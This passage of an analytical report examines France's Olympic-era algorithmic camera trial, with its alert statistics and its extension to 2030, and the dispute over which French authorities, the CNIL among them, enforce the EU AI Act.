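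At stations, the software had the most trouble detecting abandoned objects. It sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as luggage. It also could not determine whether the person beside a bag was its owner, because it could not distinguish one individual from another. A system that tracked individuals would probably do better, so protecting privacy may reduce accuracy somewhat.

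Even correct alerts were seldom useful. RATP's software sent 2,085 alerts of the three kinds in the table during the Olympics, and RATP judged 14 of them relevant to its work, or about one in 150. Many correct alerts concern people who are allowed to be there, such as maintenance workers. Of SNCF's 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics, 168 were false, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and the remaining 21 were worth checking.

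The number of incidents the software missed is largely unknown, because its users rarely had staff watch the same footage and compare. SNCF searched its incident reports and found no missed cases, but the Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics. The committee would have liked staff to stage incidents, for example by leaving a bag on purpose.

Few alerts led to an intervention on the ground. The Sénat counted one by the Paris police and seven by SNCF, at a cost of more than €110,000 each. Cost per intervention is a harsh measure, since an alert can help an operator even if nobody goes to the scene. The police counted 55 alerts during the Paralympics that led their command room to act, presumably including cases where it sent no officers. But during the Cannes film festival, staff managed to process 25,639 of the 37,194 alarms, and none of those required an officer to attend.

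The committee called the operational benefit "limited but real" and found that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties, but it criticised the information given to the public as too discreet. According to Dumortier (2026), in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO*, neither the committee nor members of parliament thought the cameras had contributed significantly to security at the Games.

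The Games were a poor test, however. With so many police on the streets, officers often spotted trouble without the software's help. Most other events lasted only two or three days, which left little time to adjust the software. The Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the technology or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial.

### BriefCam and software outside the trial

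Public bodies were also using video analysis outside the trial. On 5 December 2024, the CNIL announced several formal notices over the use of BriefCam and similar software by the state and municipalities. BriefCam is an Israeli product that can include facial recognition. A deputy had passed on complaints from residents of Massy, near Paris, in a question published by the Assemblée nationale. The residents complained that their town had become a test site for such software without consultation.

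A formal notice orders an organisation to comply by a deadline but does not fine it. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) restated the 2022 rule that, outside the Olympic trial, augmented cameras in public space were in principle forbidden unless their purpose was purely statistical. Separate rules apply to investigators who search recorded footage after an offence.

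Despite the rule, some shops use software that analyses customers' movements to detect theft. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that such systems remain widespread although both the Conseil d'État and the CNIL have found them illegal. In 2026 a deputy tried to legalise them through an amendment, but a joint committee of both houses of parliament removed it.

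### Extending the trial to 2030

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a law on transport security. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had no link, even an indirect one, with the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. The trial had already expired by that date. The Council ruled on parliamentary procedure and did not decide the merits of the cameras.

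Parliament then revived the trial through the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. The date was odd because the trial would have ended more than two years before the Games that justified it.

The RIPOST law of 2026, a broad public order law that also covers illegal raves and dangerous driving, made the next extension. The government's amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, moved the end date to 31 December 2030. Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues, from the Green group, tried to keep the 2027 date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the cameras were effective. Parliament adopted the law in July, and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The camera provisions remain in the law as Article 50.

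Article 50 also extends the trial beyond events such as concerts and matches. The police can use the software around buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed, permanently or in exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. An authorisation can last three months, and the prefect can renew it for as long as the threat continues. The interior ministry is to list the buildings in an order, which had not been published when La Quadrature du Net wrote in September 2026.

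The Senate had recommended something similar in February 2025, because short events under heavy police protection had provided so little evidence. It wanted the technology used in clearly defined zones with serious risks, and made permanent by Parliament only if it proved effective and respected civil liberties. A separate bill would go further and allow general use of the cameras. It reached the Senate's law committee on 12 May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026).

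### Whether supervision makes the cameras permanent

La Quadrature du Net calls this sequence a strategy of small steps, which gets people used to the cameras and prevents a real debate about whether to have them. The Human Rights League (LDH) had pointed out in *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024) that even the original trial was to run well past the Games. Prefects also interpreted the serious-risk condition broadly and authorised the software for Taylor Swift concerts and football matches. La Quadrature du Net fears that authorisations renewable every three months will become almost permanent.

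The objection also applies to the CNIL, whose staff advised suppliers before the trial and inspected users during it. This supervision made the technology easier to defend. When the Sénat argued for an extension, it cited both the CNIL's inspections and the committee's finding on civil liberties.

The CNIL responds that the choice belongs to the legislature. Before the Games, it said that only a new law could extend the trial, and called for a democratic debate. Dutheillet de Lamothe also told the councillors that automated surveillance of public space was a political choice. This is legally correct, and refusing to supervise would hardly have prevented the software's use, since cities were using it before the trial. But it does not answer the complaint that supervision influences the choice. A regulator that finds a trial lawful gives Parliament a reason to continue it, even if the regulator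 takes no position on whether to do so.

The extensions also weaken the test that he described on France Inter. The mediocre results became a reason to try the cameras for longer, when good results would have been a reason to keep them. For the trial to determine whether the cameras should stay, Parliament would need to decide in advance which results would end it, for example by setting a minimum share of useful alerts or a maximum number of missed incidents. It would also need someone to measure those results, and in September 2026 La Quadrature du Net was still asking whether the evaluation committee would continue.

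## Who enforces the EU AI Act in France

In September 2024, Dutheillet de Lamothe argued to the Paris councillors that the CNIL should help to enforce the AI Act, and security cameras were one of his examples. The Act works much like a product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions for risky ones and leaves most other software alone.

The eight original bans include social scoring, predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils. High-risk systems are legal, but their developers must assess the risks, check the training data, document how the system works and make sure a person can oversee it. These systems include standalone software, such as tools that sort CVs or assess asylum applications, and parts of products that already have to pass safety checks,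 such as medical devices. Chatbots and generated images, sound and text come under lighter transparency rules.

The EU has no inspectorate that could visit every employer, hospital and police force using such systems. Each country must therefore name market surveillance authorities, which check systems, order changes and can take systems off the market. Each country also needs a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt for many uses. Central supervision makes sense for these models because a few companies make them and every country uses the same ones.

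### His case for the CNIL

Pénélope Komites asked at the hearing what had become of the proposal, in a National Assembly report of February 2024, to turn the CNIL into a high authority for data protection, with AI as part of its job. According to the Ville de Paris minutes, Dutheillet de Lamothe replied that the idea was still alive and that the Conseil d'État, the Senate and the Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, had all come to the same conclusion. The Conseil d'État, his own institution, had made its proposal in 2022.

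Dutheillet de Lamothe's main argument was that the risks of AI are directly proportional to how much personal data it uses and how sensitive that data is. A system that predicts rain, or when the Seine will flood, can grow to any size without any risk to people. Once a system uses data about people, the risk rises with the amount, and it rises faster for data on health, religion or opinions than for shoe sizes.

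He added that the CNIL was already asking the questions that the AI Act would raise: what the risks are, what measures offset them, what people are told, how they exercise their rights, and whether the system is secure. He said it would therefore make sense for the CNIL, while applying the GDPR, to also regulate AI in fields that use a lot of personal data, such as biometric checks, security cameras and software that analyses CVs.

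Dutheillet de Lamothe said the CNIL had about 30 inspectors to check every computer in France that holds personal data. They rarely found AI on those computers in 2024, but he expected them to find it more often in twenty years, when they would be competent to say whether the Act bans a particular use.

He gave the city similar advice about its own staff. Émile Meunier had suggested an AI office for all of city hall, led by a lawyer and including some engineers. Dutheillet de Lamothe would not tell Paris how to organise itself, but he thought it was right to combine lawyers and engineers, and sensible to merge the jobs of AI lead and data protection officer.

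He also conceded that the government, not the CNIL, would make the choice when drafting a bill, which Parliament would then vote on. He said Marie-Laure Denis had already made the case to the government publicly, so he was defending the CNIL's position as well as his own.

### Where the argument holds

It holds well for the three fields he named. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants. Under the GDPR, the employer must tell applicants how it uses their data and let them contest a purely automated rejection. Under the AI Act, the developer must check the training data for bias, and the employer must have a competent person oversee the ranking. If separate authorities enforced the two laws, they would ask for many of the same documents.

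The GDPR already reaches some automated decisions without any help from the AI Act. The CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a fine of nearly €825 million on Uber over such decisions. (Uber's European company is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority would normally lead the case.)

Even in these fields, the risk is not proportional to the sensitivity of the data. A CV is usually less sensitive than a medical file, but a bad ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Using more sensitive data can sometimes even reduce the harm, because checking whether the program rejects applicants of one religion more often requires knowing each applicant's religion.

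The EU accepted this when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Union européenne's *Règlement (UE) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more AI developers and users process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One of its examples is a tool that assesses applications for public licences or permits. The amendment counts against his rule but supports his conclusion, because deciding when such processing is strictly necessary is a data protection question, and the CNIL has long experience with such questions.

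His flood example is weaker. A model that forecasts the level of the Seine needs no personal data, but people could drown if it misses a flood. He was presumably thinking of privacy and discrimination. The AI Act also protects health and safety, where the harm depends on whether the system works. An industrial robot that fails to detect a worker's hand is dangerous whether or not it processes personal data, and data protection inspectors have no particular skill in testing robots.

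The EU's amendments have since taken machinery out of the AI Act's scope and left it to the separate law on machines. In *Proposition de résolution européenne*, a draft resolution for the French Senate, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) regretted this change and wrote that, without an impact assessment, nobody could tell whether that law protects people as well as the AI Act does.

General-purpose models are a harder case for him, because some of the worst harms they could do, such as helping an attacker shut down a power grid, have little to do with anyone's data. The AI Office supervises these models, and the amendments give it exclusive powers over some of the systems built on them. The two senators objected that national authorities could then do nothing about such a system even if the Office declined to act. They would have preferred a rule under which national authorities give up a case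 only when the Office wants to take it. The CNIL would still have its GDPR powers over a chatbot of this kind, but no powers under the AI Act.

His point about inspectors works better for the bans than for the high-risk rules. The bans apply to anyone who uses a forbidden system, so an inspector who finds emotion-recognition software on an employer's computer has found the offender. Most of the high-risk duties fall on the developer, which may be in another country.

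### Sharing the work among regulators

The alternative was to let each regulator handle AI in its own field. A banking supervisor knows how lenders assess borrowers, and an authority that tests medical devices knows how they fail. Companies would also keep dealing with the regulators they already know. The AI Act favours this approach. It makes financial supervisors responsible for AI in banks by default, and makes the authorities that already check regulated products responsible for the AI in them. For police, migration and justice uses, it requires a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions of independence.

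The Senate had added references to AI to the CNIL's duties in a bill on simplifying economic life. Two deputies, Terlier and Bothorel (2025), proposed removing them in *Amendement n° CS224*, and the National Assembly's special committee agreed in March 2025. The deputies argued that the Act already divided the work among several authorities and defined part of the CNIL's role, and that a separate law would have to settle the rest by 2 August 2025. They also thought it wrong to favour AI over other technologies, and complained that the Senate had not defined the "respectful" innovation it wanted the CNIL to support.

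The government had still announced nothing in May 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), while the CNIL was asking for the role. On 9 September, after Dutheillet de Lamothe had left the post, the economy ministry published a scheme with seventeen market surveillance authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from January 2026, sets out the main roles:

| Body | Role in the scheme |
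|---|---|
| CNIL | 15 uses of AI |
| DGCCRF, the directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control | 14 uses; operational coordination |
| Arcom, the broadcasting and online media regulator | 7 uses |
| Fourteen other authorities | Generally one to three uses each |
| DGE, the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises | Strategic coordination; represents France on the EU's AI Board |
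| ANSSI (cybersecurity) and PEReN (expertise on digital platforms) | Technical help for all the authorities |

According to *France's Implementation Status*, a page by the compliance company Glacis, the CNIL's areas of responsibility include emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric traits, predictive policing and, jointly with the DGCCRF, social scoring. In *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law*, Bertuzzi (2025) described the CNIL's role as prominent.

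Dutheillet de Lamothe's argument therefore won the CNIL more uses of AI to supervise than any other body, but the two coordinating roles went to directorates of the economy ministry. He had not cited the CNIL's independence, which may be the better argument for it. The Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, and a ministry that also wants French AI companies to grow is an awkward choice to coordinate those authorities. The problem is smaller for policing, where the state itself uses the technology, because the scheme puts the CNIL in charge of supervising predictive policing.

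Sharing also creates practical problems. The DGCCRF and Arcom would almost always share oversight of a use with at least one other authority, so the authorities involved would need to agree on who inspects and whose interpretation counts. However, the pool of technical experts would help with hiring, which Dutheillet de Lamothe knew was difficult because he could not match private salaries. It would have been harder still with seventeen authorities competing for the same few engineers.

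Few other governments have put data protection authorities in charge. In the Future of Life Institute's June 2026 survey, only Luxembourg's draft law would make its data protection authority both the main market surveillance authority and the single point of contact. Under the Dutch draft, the data protection authority would share coordination with a digital infrastructure regulator. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Cyprus its communications commissioner, and Ireland fifteen existing bodies.

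### The position in December 2026

A scheme published by a ministry does not give anyone legal powers, so the government put the necessary provisions into a bill of November 2025 that adapts French law to various EU rules. It later withdrew the part naming the authorities, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. France had already missed the deadline of 2 August 2025, as had many other countries. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

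On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed France among the countries with only a proposal, which would make the DGCCRF coordinator and single point of contact. A month earlier, MLex's *High-risk AI regulation is priority this year, CNIL says in annual report* (2026) had called the CNIL "the designated supervisory authority", but this probably referred to the government's scheme. It is unclear whether Parliament has passed the law since June. At the Paris hearing, Félicien Vallet said the CNIL was attending the Commission's events without official designation and hoped the situation would be clearer in two years, a period that ended in September 2026.

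The delay matters most for the Act's bans. They bind companies and public bodies directly because the Act is an EU regulation, but a French authority needs a national law before it can investigate and fine anyone under them. Most banned systems process personal data, so the CNIL can use the GDPR against those systems in the meantime.

For high-risk systems, the EU has given France more time. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the main dates, as summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and added two bans. The timetable is now:

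| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce the rules on those models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on the market |
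| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The new bans cover tools made to produce this kind of material. A company also breaks them if its general image generator predictably and repeatedly produces such material and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The preamble to the EU regulation gives late technical standards and late national arrangements as reasons why compliance had become harder than expected. France's own delay was therefore part of the reason the EU postponed the rules. Morin-Desailly and Daniel accepted the postponement because fixed dates give companies certainty, but criticised the EU for rushing the negotiations and not doing an impact assessment.

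### Staff and joint guidance

The CNIL will need staff to enforce the law, whatever its terms. Dutheillet de Lamothe told the councillors that Parliament and the government had given the authority more money after the GDPR, and that the CNIL should ask for more. The CNIL published its annual report for 2025 in May 2026, under Denis's presidency. According to MLex's summary, the authority is putting high-risk AI at the forefront of its work for the year, while referring to "limited resources relative to its growing workload".

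The CNIL received 20,150 complaints in 2025, up 10 per cent from 2024, and 6,167 reports of data breaches, up 9.5 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. It planned to devote half of its inspections and enforcement in 2026 to data security. If it still has about 30 inspectors, that leaves the equivalent of about 15 for everything else, including AI.

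These figures weaken his practical argument. He was right that an inspector already looking at an employer's CV software can check compliance with two laws in one visit, which costs less than sending two inspectors. But the visit still takes longer than a GDPR inspection alone, and fifteen uses of AI would bring the CNIL new work. The CNIL would therefore need more money, even though the overlap saves money for the state as a whole.

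The CNIL has made more progress on guidance, which it can publish without waiting for Parliament. Its 2026 programme covers both the GDPR and parts of the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*. Nacera Bekhat, the CNIL's head of economic affairs, said helping companies comply with both laws would be a priority. *GDPR-AI Act interplay is key priority for French digital regulator* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an interview in which she warned that companies could create needless work for themselves by treating the two laws as separate exercises.

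This is close to Dutheillet de Lamothe's argument that overlapping questions should be answered together, though he was writing about regulators rather than companies. But he had wanted the same authority to write the guidance and enforce both laws in the fields where they overlap most. Under the government's scheme, the CNIL's reading of the AI Act would not bind the other sixteen authorities. If a company followed CNIL guidance on a use that the CNIL and the DGCCRF both oversee, the DGCCRF could still disagree with that guidance.
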